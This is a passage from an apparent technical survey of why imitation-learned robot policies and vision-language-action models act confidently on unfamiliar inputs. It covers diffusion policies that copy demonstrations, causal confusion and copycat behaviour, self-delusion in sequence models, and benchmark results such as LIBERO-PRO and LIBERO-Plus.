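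Whether this drift lowers a policy's confidence depends on the demonstrations. If the demonstrators turned left, turned right and went straight equally often, the constant guess gives each action a probability of one third, and the policy appears uncertain. If they went straight 90% of the time, the constant guess is 90% straight. Such a policy could have a confidence of 0.9 on an unfamiliar gravel road but only 0.5 at a familiar fork where the demonstrators split evenly. A monitor that stopped the car whenever confidence was low would then stop it at the fork and not on the gravel road.

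For a squared-error policy, the constant guess is the average action, again with no indication of uncertainty. Drifting toward the constant guess helps most when the policy also learns a variance, because the predicted variance then moves toward the spread of all demonstrated actions, which is usually much larger than the spread at any one observation. In the Gaussian models of Kang and colleagues, the predicted variance rose as the inputs became less familiar.

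A policy that falls back on an average action still acts rather than stopping. Kang and colleagues set up a task in which a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4, and abstaining earned nothing. They trained one network to predict the points for each option. With ten equally common labels, always guessing the same label earns $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$ points on average, so abstaining is the best constant choice. This network abstained more often as the images became stranger. An ordinary classifier, trained without an "abstain" label, almost never abstained. A cloned policy likewise has no training examples of abstaining unless its demonstrator sometimes stopped and asked for help. This comparison is an inference, because Kang and colleagues did not test imitation learning.

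### How certainty and caution fit together

The ReLU theorem and the drift toward a constant involve different ways of being far from the data. The theorem covers inputs scaled up along a fixed direction, which makes their features grow. Kang and colleagues tested images and texts of ordinary size but unusual content, and the features of these inputs mostly shrank.

Adding one more input to the cup example shows both effects. Let the logit be $2x + 0y + b$, where $y$ is the brightness of the room, which training gave no weight, and $b$ is the bias. With the cup at $x = 5$, the policy is nearly certain to reach right. If only the brightness is unusual, with $x = 0$ and a large $y$, the logit is just $b$. The probability of reaching right is then 0.5 if the demonstrations were balanced ($b$ is about 0), and 0.9 if nine in ten of them reached right ($b$ is about 2.2).

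The exceptions Kang and colleagues report are consistent with this explanation. When they altered images of digits to mislead a classifier, the features became larger than those of normal digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant guess. Adding speckled noise to faces had the same effect on a network that estimated age, and its estimates went up, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce a confident answer if it contains enough of a pattern the network relies on. The table with the missing salad dressing in *LIBERO-PRO* looked almost exactly like the training scenes, so there is little reason to expect its features shrank much.

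### Why exact denoising copies the demonstrations

A diffusion policy learns by adding noise to demonstrated actions and predicting how to remove it. For a finite dataset there is an exact formula for the best prediction, and running the denoising process with it produces copies of the training actions. At an observation from the training set, it returns only the action stored with that observation. Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, extend the formula to new observations and use it to control a robot without training a neural network. Apart from a scaling factor and some optional smoothing, the estimate of the clean action is a weighted average of all the demonstrated actions $a_i$:

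$$\hat a = \sum_i w_i a_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|a - a_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\|z - z_i\|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the partly denoised action, $\sigma$ is the current noise level, $z$ is a description of the present observation, $z_i$ is the description stored with demonstration $i$, and $h$ controls how quickly the weight falls as $z_i$ gets further from $z$.

The weights become more extreme as the noise level $\sigma$ falls. Suppose two demonstrations with equally similar observations have actions $-1$ and $+1$, and the partly denoised action is 0.2. With $\sigma = 1$, the weights are about 0.4 and 0.6, and the estimate is about 0.2. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the second demonstration has a weight of 0.99995, and the estimate is practically $+1$. The process therefore ends at one of the stored actions instead of somewhere between them.

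The weights also depend on how much closer the observation is to one demonstration than to another, not on whether it is close to either. With $h = 1$ and the action term ignored, if the two nearest demonstrations lie at distances 1 and 2, the nearer one gets 0.82 of their combined weight. If they lie at distances 10 and 11, it gets 0.99997. So for a fixed $h$ and the same gap in distance, the nearer demonstration gets a larger share of the weight as the observation moves away from both, much as the two-action policy became more certain about a distant cup.

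A neural network only approximates the exact formula. Mishra and Manchester explain that image generators produce new pictures, not just copies, because of their approximation errors, including a tendency to smooth between examples. We need experiments to find out how closely a trained policy comes to copying.

### The cup-grasping experiment

In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup with a real robot arm. They recorded 30 demonstrations with the cup at evenly spaced positions and left a square in the middle of the workspace empty. Each position had a single demonstration, so the data contained only one way to grasp the cup there. The policy received images from a fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist.

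After checking that the policy could repeat the 30 demonstrations, they tested it in four conditions:

- They placed the cup between training positions.
- They moved the cup slowly from one training position to another through the empty square.
- They moved the cup from a training position out of the fixed camera's view.
- They left the cup in a training position and added distractions, which included a hammer, a roll of tape, changed lighting, and pictures of a cat and a dog in place of the fixed camera's image.

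A policy that had learned a general rule for reaching should blend neighboring motions in the first condition. One would expect it to get gradually worse in the second and third, and to move erratically when shown a cat. To see whether the policy was copying instead, He and colleagues compared each motion $r$ with the closest training motion, $\tau_1$, and the second closest, $\tau_2$:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{distance}(r,\tau_1)}{\text{distance}(\tau_1,\tau_2)}$$

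An exact copy of a training motion scores 1, and a motion halfway between two training motions scores 0.5. If the training motions are 8 centimeters apart on average and the robot stays within 4 millimeters of one of them, the score is 0.95.

In all four conditions, the policy almost exactly reproduced one of its training motions. With the cup between four training positions, the arm followed the motion for one of the four. With distractions, the score for the closest training motion stayed near 1. The policy tended to repeat the same one or two motions for unfamiliar images, and even the pictures of a cat and a dog led to a motion that closely resembled a training motion. In seven tests with the cup in a training position, it picked the right motion five times and a wrong one twice.

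The score measures only copying, and He and colleagues do not claim that the copied motions were useful. A policy can copy a motion perfectly and still reach for a place where there is no cup. The motion would look as smooth as a successful grasp because it was one in the demonstration.

Sampling several actions might not reveal the mistake. If one demonstration dominates, different starting noise leads to the same stored motion, so the samples can all cluster tightly in the wrong place.

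*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* measures this in an artificial task. For each observation, a valid action could fall in any of four narrow intervals. The training set had 1,000 observations with one action each. At each new observation, the policy's samples clustered tightly around a single point, however far the observation was from the training data. At 58% of these observations, fewer than 15 of 1,000 samples were valid. The valid intervals cover 40% of the range they span, so a point chosen at random in that range would miss about 60% of the time. The policy therefore did little better than chance at locating valid actions, even though its samples agreed closely. The samples also matched training actions less often as the distance from the training data grew, so samples can agree closely without exactly copying a training action.

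### Replacing the policy with a lookup table

If a diffusion policy works like a lookup table, a real lookup table should perform about as well. He and colleagues built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). An encoder network turns the camera images, and optionally the arm's pose, into a short list of numbers. The encoder learns to give similar lists to altered versions of the same recorded moment and dissimilar lists to different moments. When the robot runs, ALT finds the stored moment most similar to the present one and replays the motion that followed it.

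ALT and the diffusion policy both succeeded every time with the cup in its training positions. ALT took about 9 milliseconds to select a motion and used 45.5 megabytes of memory, while the diffusion policy took 2.65 seconds and used 5.3 gigabytes. ALT also measures how similar the present moment is to its best match. If the similarity falls below a threshold, ALT raises an alarm and the robot takes a safe fallback action. The number of alarms depends heavily on the threshold. Without the arm's pose as an input, ALT flagged all seven distraction tests at a threshold of 0.9 but only two at 0.75.

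The result comes from one grasping task with 30 demonstrations, and He and colleagues say it may not hold for larger datasets. The animal pictures replaced the view from only one of the two cameras, so the wrist camera may have helped the policy choose the right motion in some tests.

### Evidence from larger datasets

Later work supports part of the lookup-table account. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained two diffusion policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations of a simulated threading task. They gave both policies the same unseen observations and the same starting noise. As training went on, the policies' actions first became more alike and then moved apart, while each policy's actions moved closer to its own training set. The policies seem to have learned the general pattern before fitting the particular examples. Late in training, error in the last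 stages of denoising rose most for observations with few similar demonstrations.

Longer training also made samples agree more without making them better. In one example from Sun and colleagues, 64 sampled actions lay closer together after 800 passes through the data than after 50, but the best of the 64 was farther from the expert's action. They also ran the threading policy 32 times from each of 500 starting conditions. Late in training, there were more conditions from which the policy succeeded on most attempts, but also more from which it failed all 32 times and another attempt was unlikely to help.

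Stopping training early is not a simple remedy, because some of the fitting that makes a policy copy its demonstrations also makes it precise enough to work. When He et al. stopped training their cup-grasping policy at its lowest error on held-out demonstrations, it could not yet reproduce even the training motions accurately.

Other results count against a simple lookup table. Mishra and Manchester tested a policy that copied the action from the nearest recorded state, and compared it with their closed-form policy and with published results for a neural diffusion policy. The success rates on three simulated tasks were:

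| Policy | Picking up a can | Fitting a square nut | Passing an object between two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest recorded state | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Closed-form diffusion | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Neural diffusion (transformer) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The closed-form policy copies demonstrated actions where data are sparse but blends them where several demonstrations have similar observations. Blending and a better measure of similarity evidently matter. He and colleagues found a related result in the cup task, where matching raw images without a learned encoder succeeded only 63.3% of the time. Even if a diffusion policy retrieves stored motions, much of what it has learned is which situations count as similar.

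Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, offer an explanation for agreement among samples that doesn't depend on copying. They sampled actions from flow policies in situations chosen to be ambiguous, including the T-shaped block that a robot can go around on either side. The samples formed a single cluster. Averaging 64 samples should cause failures if some go left and others go right, but it hardly affected success, which on the T-block task was 0.95 with averaging and 0.97 without. With few demonstrations and high-dimensional observations, the data rarely contain two different actions for nearly the same observation, so a policy can fit them by switching sharply from one action to another as the observation changes. This could also explain why Chi and colleagues saw their policy take both routes around the block, since small differences in the observation may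 have determined the route.

On such data, a policy that can represent several actions behaves much like one that outputs a single action. Pan and colleagues trained the same networks with plain squared error, and these matched flow policies on most of 28 benchmarks, including tests with a fine-tuned π0. Flow policies did better mainly on tasks that require high precision. Pan and colleagues link this advantage to the flow policies' tendency to produce plausible actions even at unfamiliar observations. That tendency can help a robot recover from a small error, but it may also make an inappropriate action harder to recognize from the action alone.

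With enough data, a network can stop copying its training examples. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a large network trained to generate points on the outline of a star reproduced its training points when it had only 20, but learned the whole outline when it had 100,000. In the artificial task with four valid intervals, the policy recovered all four once it had 100,000 examples, even though each observation still came with only one action. Whether a policy stops copying depends on how densely the data cover the situations it meets, so a large robot dataset may still be sparse for a particular task.

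It is an open question whether the largest policies, such as π0.5, retrieve stored motions, as the cup-grasping policy appeared to do. Sun and colleagues trained π0.5, a successor to π0, on 65 simulated household tasks with 100 demonstrations each. As with the small policies, the share of starting conditions from which at least one of many attempts succeeded peaked and then fell, while success on single attempts held up for longer. This is consistent with memorization, but the small threading policy was the only one for which they checked whether actions moved toward the training set.

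## Policies that follow the wrong cue or their own past actions

A policy can act confidently in the wrong situation because it relies on a cue that merely accompanied the expert's action in the demonstrations. As long as the cue and the real reason for the action occur together, the policy can fit the data equally well by relying on either.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, and an identical network learns from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the demonstrations, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although braking is what turns the light on. Researchers usually call this mistake causal confusion.

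A made-up example shows why a network would learn to rely on the brake light. Suppose the driver brakes once in every 500 video frames, for 50 frames, and the light lags by one frame. A policy that looks only at the light matches the driver on 498 of the 500 frames, and its log loss is 93% lower than that of a policy that ignores its input. The light is off on 450 frames, and the driver starts to brake on one of them. So when a pedestrian steps into the road and the light is off, the policy assigns a probability of 449/450, or 0.998, to driving on. It doesn't brake, so the light stays off, and the policy makes the same prediction on the next frame.

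De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in five simulated tasks: driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged robot (Hopper), and three Atari games. Some policies received the expert's previous action as an extra input, which in the games was a number drawn on the screen. Others received random noise in its place or the unaltered image. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. With enough data, the policies without the extra input approached the expert's reward, while the others needed far more demonstrations to do so or never did. In *Pong*, the policy that received the previous action had a lower validation loss but a worse score than the policy without it.

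Their remedy is to test which inputs matter. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. They train one network, switching off a random subset of its inputs each time and supplying a record of which ones are off, so that it learns a policy for every subset. Then they run some of these policies and compare the total rewards, or ask the expert about states where the policies disagree most. They fit a linear model to the results to estimate how much each input helps, so they don't have to try every subset.

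On MountainCar and Hopper, comparing rewards identified the true causes within tens of episodes. Asking the expert also worked with few queries, whereas DAgger needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. But the method needs each input to represent one thing. For the Atari games, a separate network first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, and asking the expert was then ineffective. The researchers had also planted the misleading cue themselves. A later method, from *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), finds misleading inputs by varying the starting state, so it needs neither rewards nor expert queries. It was also tested on small simulated tasks.

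### Repeating the last action

The previous action can become a misleading cue even when no one adds it to the input. A policy that receives several recent frames can infer the last action from the differences between them, and consecutive actions are usually similar. In the braking example, a driver who braked on the last frame brakes on the next one 49 times out of 50. A policy that based its prediction only on the last action would therefore give braking a probability of 0.98 throughout a stop. If it always took the most likely action, the car would never move again. If it sampled its actions, the car would set off after 50 frames on average, regardless of the color of the traffic light.

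In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained a policy to drive in a simulator using a camera image and the car's own speed. The car sometimes stopped and did not restart, which they called the inertia problem. Stationary cars in the demonstrations nearly always stayed stationary in the next frame, so zero speed predicted no throttle.

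More training data made a driving policy worse in unfamiliar conditions. In a new town with new weather and no traffic, a policy trained on 10 hours of driving reached its goal in 91% of episodes and timed out in 4%. A policy trained on 100 hours reached its goal in 55% and timed out in 42%. In the training town and weather, the two policies timed out in only 1% and 2% of episodes. Codevilla and colleagues explain that additional driving data mostly repeats the same common behavior, so its variety grows too slowly.

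They also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use visual cues to decide when to move. With 10 hours of data, this raised success in the unfamiliar town and weather from 66% to 90%, but some cars still stalled. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports fewer stalls with an explicit stop-or-go signal, although some remained. Moving traffic helped, because a change in the scene could prompt a stationary car to restart.

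Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, named this the copycat problem and devised a test for it. They trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. On all six simulated robots, the cloned policy was easier to predict than the expert. On Hopper, the network's mean squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. One cloned walker kept its knee extended until it fell over, and some clones of a two-legged runner, HalfCheetah, never started moving.

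To discourage copying, they added a second network that learns to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to make this difficult. Hiding everything about the previous action would also remove information the policy needs. They therefore gave the second network the correct next action, so the policy had to hide only the information about the previous action that the next one did not already reveal. On Hopper, this step alone raised the reward from 293 to 683, while the error in predicting the expert's actions became about ten times larger. Selecting by validation loss would therefore have kept the worse policy. The full method, which also limits how much information the features carry, reached 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. In tests with images instead of joint positions, the improvement was not significant.

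### Three regimes of covariate shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that policies rely too heavily on past actions but reject the causal explanation. They found no hidden variable that influenced both the state and the expert's action in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, so plain cloning would recover the expert given unlimited, sufficiently varied data and a flexible enough policy. They attribute the problem to ordinary covariate shift made worse by feedback. If a car brakes once by mistake, its next input includes "just braked", which makes it brake again. Cars that have just braked on an open road are rare in the demonstrations but common in the policy's own rollouts.

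They distinguish three regimes, according to whether the policy can represent the expert and whether the expert's data covers the states that the policy will reach:

- **Easy:** The policy can match the expert exactly. Enough data brings the error to zero, so there is nothing to compound.
- **Goldilocks:** The policy can't match the expert exactly, but it visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does. The extra cost of cloning is at most $\min(TCu\epsilon,\ T^2\epsilon)$, where $T$, $u$ and $\epsilon$ are the horizon, the cost of one wrong action and the error rate on the expert's states, as before.
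- **Hard:** The policy can't match the expert and also reaches states that the expert never visits. The bound is $T^2\epsilon$, and only further access to the expert can improve it in general.

With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.001, $u = 1$ and $C = 20$, the Goldilocks bound is 2, compared with 10 in the hard regime. Spencer and colleagues propose to lower it further by running the policy in a simulator, estimating how often it visits each state, and giving more weight to demonstrations of the states it visits most. If those estimates are exact and the weighted error is still 0.001, the bound falls to 0.1 without querying the expert again.

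They could not show this advantage on the usual benchmarks because plain cloning already did too well. With 25 demonstrations, it scored the maximum of 500 on a pole-balancing task, 3,258 on Hopper against the expert's 3,554, and 4,605 on a simulated runner against the expert's 4,487. They also repeated experiments from earlier papers that had reported poor results for cloning, including those of de Haan and colleagues, and got reasonable results with better optimization and different model classes. They conclude that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime and don't reproduce the compounding errors seen on robots in practice.

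This criticism weakens the evidence from planted cues more than the evidence from driving. Codevilla's expert was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian, but the policy had one camera image and a speed reading. Spencer and colleagues concede that when something hidden from the policy influences the expert, the causal account is right and cloning can fail even with infinite data.

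### Longer memories in current policies

Newer policies tend to copy their past actions less. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, applied a similar predictability test to policies that received past observations. Policies trained by plain regression were still more predictable from their previous action than the expert was. Diffusion policies were much less predictable than the expert, so they used the past too little.

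A long history can mislead a policy in other ways. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot enter a seven-digit password, which required counting the buttons it had pressed. When they also trained the policy to predict that count, it counted better on unseen demonstrations, but on its own rollouts its counting accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and its success rate from 56% to 19%. The policy had evidently learned to count from signs that held only in expert histories. Mark and colleagues attribute this to a lack of coverage, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. That agrees with Spencer and colleagues, because even training the policy to predict exactly the right quantity didn't help without suitable data.

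Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*. They found that, with enough demonstrations and a suitable architecture, their diffusion policies could use long histories without collapsing. When the policies failed, the main cause seemed to be poor handling of the object rather than a failure to remember. They add that nobody has yet rigorously tested how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

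### How a guess becomes evidence

When the expert knows something the policy can't observe, a policy with a memory can become more confident just by acting. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. A sequence model, which predicts each item from everything before it, learns from these recordings and then has to choose a box itself.

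1. The prize was in each box half the time, so the model gives each choice a probability of 0.5. This is correct, since it doesn't know where the prize is.
2. The model samples an action and gets box 1.
3. This choice becomes part of the model's input, in the same form as an expert's choice. In the recordings, the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there. By Bayes' rule, the probability that box 1 holds the prize becomes

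$$\frac{0.5\times 1}{0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0}=1$$

4. The model now predicts the prize with certainty, although its real chance is still 0.5. Had it sampled box 2, it would have been just as certain about box 2.

The model fits the recordings perfectly, but it mistakenly treats its own random choice as the choice of someone who knew the answer. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, written $do(a)$ in causal inference. The calculation then leaves out how likely an informed expert would have been to choose each action, so the model learns from an action's results but not from the fact that it took the action. In the example, the probability stays at 0.5 until the box is open.

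Even repeated failure may not correct the mistake. In a second example from Ortega and colleagues, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing, the loss divides the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any one other machine, by three. But counting the play as an expert's choice multiplies those odds by six, so they double overall. After five straight losses on machine 3, the model's probability that it is the best rises from 0.2 to 0.89. If the model had treated its plays as interventions, the probability would have fallen to about 0.001.

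In one simulated run, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, even though machine 1 was the best. In a second run it settled on another wrong machine, and in a third it found the right one. When the researchers treated past actions as interventions, the model ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs.

Training a model to do this requires data in which the model acts on its own choice and an expert who knows the hidden fact then gives the right choice. DAgger collects similar labels, but for a different reason. It becomes less useful as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, whereas the bias in the box example remains no matter how flexible the model is or how many recordings it has.

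Recordings alone are generally not enough. If the model chooses box 1 and the recording shows the expert opening box 2, the rest of the recording no longer matches the model's choice. Another recording that starts with box 1 doesn't help, because the prize was somewhere else in that one. The problem becomes negligible if the observations reveal what the expert knew, as a transparent box would, but it can otherwise be serious. Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to language models, whose own earlier words become part of their input.

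### When the instruction overrides the image

Misleading cues in robot manipulation often come from the layout of the scene. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a cup is always next to a bowl during the demonstrations, so a robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. For VLAs, the written instruction can also be a misleading cue.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied six VLAs in simulated household scenes, using changes from the LIBERO-PRO benchmark. The researchers recorded where the gripper first closed and counted a "reach" if it closed on the requested object. When they swapped the positions of that object and another, five of the VLAs almost always went to the requested object's old place and closed on the wrong object. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

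This test alone can't show whether the robot was following the scene or the instruction, because both pointed to the old place. The researchers therefore kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT (a variant of OpenVLA), SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to the place for the scene's original task, almost regardless of the new instruction. Zhang and colleagues call this a scene shortcut. π0, its token-based variant π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 instead showed an instruction shortcut, going to where the newly requested object had been in training even though it was now elsewhere.

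Success rates alone don't show all of this, because a robot can reach the right object and then fail to complete the task. The table shows how often the robot reached the right object and how often it completed the task after objects had moved, first for one group of tasks and then averaged over three groups.

| Policy | Reach, object tasks | Success, object tasks | Reach, average | Success, average |
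|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.2 | 0.6 | 38.4 | 9.4 |
| SmolVLA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.9 | 0.0 |
| TurboVLA | 0.8 | 0.2 | 34.5 | 5.8 |
| π0-FAST | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.2 | 11.2 |
| π0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 37.6 | 7.5 |
| π0.5 | 22.0 | 16.6 | 62.6 | 31.7 |
| π0.5 with corrected guidance | 52.6 | 40.8 | 76.5 | 44.7 |

SmolVLA never succeeded in any group of tasks. It went to the wrong place in the object tasks, but in another group it reached the right object 88.8% of the time.

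To see why π0.5 went to the wrong place, Zhang and colleagues looked at its attention, the mechanism by which one part of the network draws on information from another. The words naming an object drew on the part of the image where the object now stood, so the network had located it. The instruction could affect the action either through the image or directly. On a stricter count excluding lucky reaches, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The network was therefore using the object's new location, but the direct route usually outweighed it.

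The correction in the last row of the table strengthens one route and weakens the other at every step of action generation. If $v$ is the policy's usual velocity, $v_g$ the change due to the image route and $v_d$ the change due to the direct route, the corrected velocity is

$$\tilde v = v + 5v_g - v_d$$

It needs no retraining, and success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%.

Zhang and colleagues review other studies in which VLAs often performed a familiar task even when the instruction was missing or different, and so appeared to ignore language. That description fits the scene shortcut but not the instruction shortcut, where the words do determine the destination. The distinction matters for the remedy. CAG, a method that strengthens the influence of the whole instruction, reduced π0.5's reaches for a moved can of soup from 21 to 5 out of 50. In most of the failed attempts,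 the gripper closed on the butter that now stood in the soup's old place.

The demonstrations alone don't determine which cue a policy follows. In the original scenes, the layout, the instruction and the object's visible position all lead to the same movement, so the training loss differs little whichever cue the policy uses. With its direct route blocked, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 original episodes. What the network learned earlier seems to matter. All three π models started from the same vision-language model and later trained on the same household demonstrations, but π0 and π0-FAST had already lost the ability to locate a named object during their general robot training, while π0.5 had kept it. These are finished models that differ in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

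How far an object had moved also affected whether π0.5 reached it. In a separate test, the policy reached every object that had moved less than 20 centimeters but only 24% of those that had moved more than 30. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policy uses visual input from near the gripper to adjust a movement after the instruction has already determined where the arm will go.

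## Tests of whether overconfidence is systematic

Any policy will sometimes fail with confidence. The failure is systematic if it recurs across architectures and tasks, goes in a predictable direction, and persists in policies that do well on familiar inputs. For example, a robot arm that reaches for a bottle's old position every time someone moves the bottle has a systematic fault, while one that misses the bottle by a few centimeters, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right, is only inaccurate.

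Counting successes is enough to show that policies fail on unfamiliar inputs, but showing that they are confident while failing also requires measuring confidence on the same rollouts, which far fewer researchers have done.

### Familiar tasks with one thing changed

Most tests of VLAs use LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks with written instructions. Its four usual suites are Spatial, Object, Goal and LIBERO-10, which has longer tasks. Zhou and colleagues point out that the test tasks have the same instructions, objects and backgrounds as the training tasks and differ only in starting positions, often too slightly to see. A policy can therefore score above 90% by repeating what worked in training.

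Their extension, LIBERO-PRO, makes larger changes. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they typed "xxx" as the instruction, it reached for the salad dressing as usual. In another test, a policy could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but failed when given one instruction to do both.

They then ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 for 50 episodes per task. Success rates fell from above 90% to nearly zero when objects started in new positions, or when the task changed to a different object or action from the training data. π0.5 did better in some cases, such as new positions in the Goal suite, where it succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, while π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4. New colors,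 wordings and backgrounds lowered success rates less, but Zhou and colleagues don't take this as a sign of understanding, because a policy that ignores its instruction wouldn't be affected by a new wording.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs under seven kinds of change. Success rates fell in all 70 combinations of policy and change. The table gives the fall in percentage points for each kind of change, averaged over policies.

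| What changed | Average fall | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 19 | 91 |
| Arm's starting pose | 60 | 45 | 88 |
| Image noise | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Object layout | 30 | 15 | 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 | 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 | 50 |
| Background | 23 | 3 | 65 |

Policies that scored high on familiar tasks still did much worse under unfamiliar conditions. OpenVLA-OFT's score fell from 97.1% to 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose. Four of the ten policies are OpenVLA or variants of it, so the ten are not fully independent.

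Fei and colleagues also looked at particular cases, because success rates don't show what the arm does when it fails. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite as with the normal instruction, and got much worse only on the longer tasks. When they swapped the requested task, such as by asking for tomato sauce in a scene where the training task was to pick up alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm usually still carried out the original task. Success fell only slightly for five of the ten policies when extra objects cluttered the table, but the policies did much worse when the target moved.

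The policies did use their camera images rather than just replay motions, though. Success fell to nearly zero when every image was blacked out. When only the outside camera was blacked out, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials, because the wrist camera kept working. But the policies' actions often didn't depend on the part of the images that should have determined the destination.

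When objects are moved or goals are changed, policies therefore err in a clear direction, toward the motion from training. Nobody has shown the same for changes in camera or starting pose, where the evidence is mainly that success rates fall.

### Newer policies on the same changes

Recent policies fail less often. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world action model, a policy that learns to predict how the scene will change as well as what to do. The model succeeded in 87.8% of LIBERO-Plus trials, 2.1 percentage points more than the next-best policy, π0.5. It succeeded in 96.2% of trials with new starting poses, which had lowered the success rate of every policy Fei and colleagues tested by at least 44 points. New viewpoints and large rearrangements of the scene remained difficult.

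Broader training data seems to explain part of the progress. *AffordanceVLA* (2026) describes a policy built on π0 that raised its overall LIBERO-Plus score from 45.5% to 62.9%. The paper attributes the gains under new viewpoints and starting poses mainly to extra training on data with more varied cameras and robots.

These averages need some caution because scores for the same named model can differ greatly between studies. In the tests reported in *VLAConf*, π0.5 succeeded in only 53.5% of LIBERO-Plus rollouts. A model with a high average can also fail regularly on one kind of change. When Zhang and colleagues swapped two objects, π0.5 usually went to the wrong place.

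### Heavier objects and the same lift

A policy can succeed in a new situation without adapting to it, if its old motion happens to be good enough. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, distinguished adaptation from success by making objects heavier and comparing how the arm lifted them.

Xu ran six VLAs on 23 LIBERO tasks with containers, 20 episodes per task in each condition. In 13 tasks the container was closed, so only the instruction could reveal the weight. For a carton of milk there were four versions:

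- the original instruction, "pick up the milk", with a mass of 31.7 grams
- "carton of milk", with the same mass
- "empty carton of milk", with the same mass
- "full carton of milk", with a mass of 308.9 grams

The container was open in the other ten tasks. Xu did not change the instruction, but drew coffee or soup inside the mug or bowl and added the weight.

People lift heavier things more slowly. To see whether the policies did, Xu took the ten commands that followed each grasp and computed

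$$R = \frac{\text{average difference between original and changed runs}}{\text{average difference between runs of the same kind}}$$

If two runs of the original task typically differ by 4 millimeters per step, and an original run and a changed run also differ by 4 millimeters, then $R = 1$ and the change had no detectable effect on the lift. Most values of $R$ were very close to 1.

Three policies changed their lifting speed, but not to suit the container's weight. SmolVLA lifted 7 to 9 millimeters per step more slowly whenever the instruction's wording changed, even when the new wording described the container as empty. π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA lifted faster when the container was visibly full.

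Every policy succeeded less often with the full containers. With the new instruction, SmolVLA dropped from 71% to 12% and OpenVLA from 81% to 49%, but most of that drop came from the rewording. Compared with the "empty" version, the extra weight lowered no policy's success by more than a further 8 points. With visible contents and an unchanged instruction, π0-FAST fell from 93% to 74% and π0.5 from 90% to 77%.

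Xu also tested whether the policies represented weight internally. Across seven VLAs, a linear classifier applied to the network's response to an object's name identified the heavier of two objects about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weight was among the hardest properties to read out, and robot training had made it harder to read out than in the original vision-language models.

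This test is demanding because LIBERO gives every object the same density. None of its training tasks linked the word "full" or the sight of coffee to a heavier load, so fine-tuning there did not teach a policy to lift differently. Using the same lift for everything can also be a reasonable strategy, and VLA-JEPA lost less than 10 points with either kind of cue. The experiment measured only behavioral confidence, showing that the motion stays the same when the situation changes.

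### Stated confidence on familiar tasks

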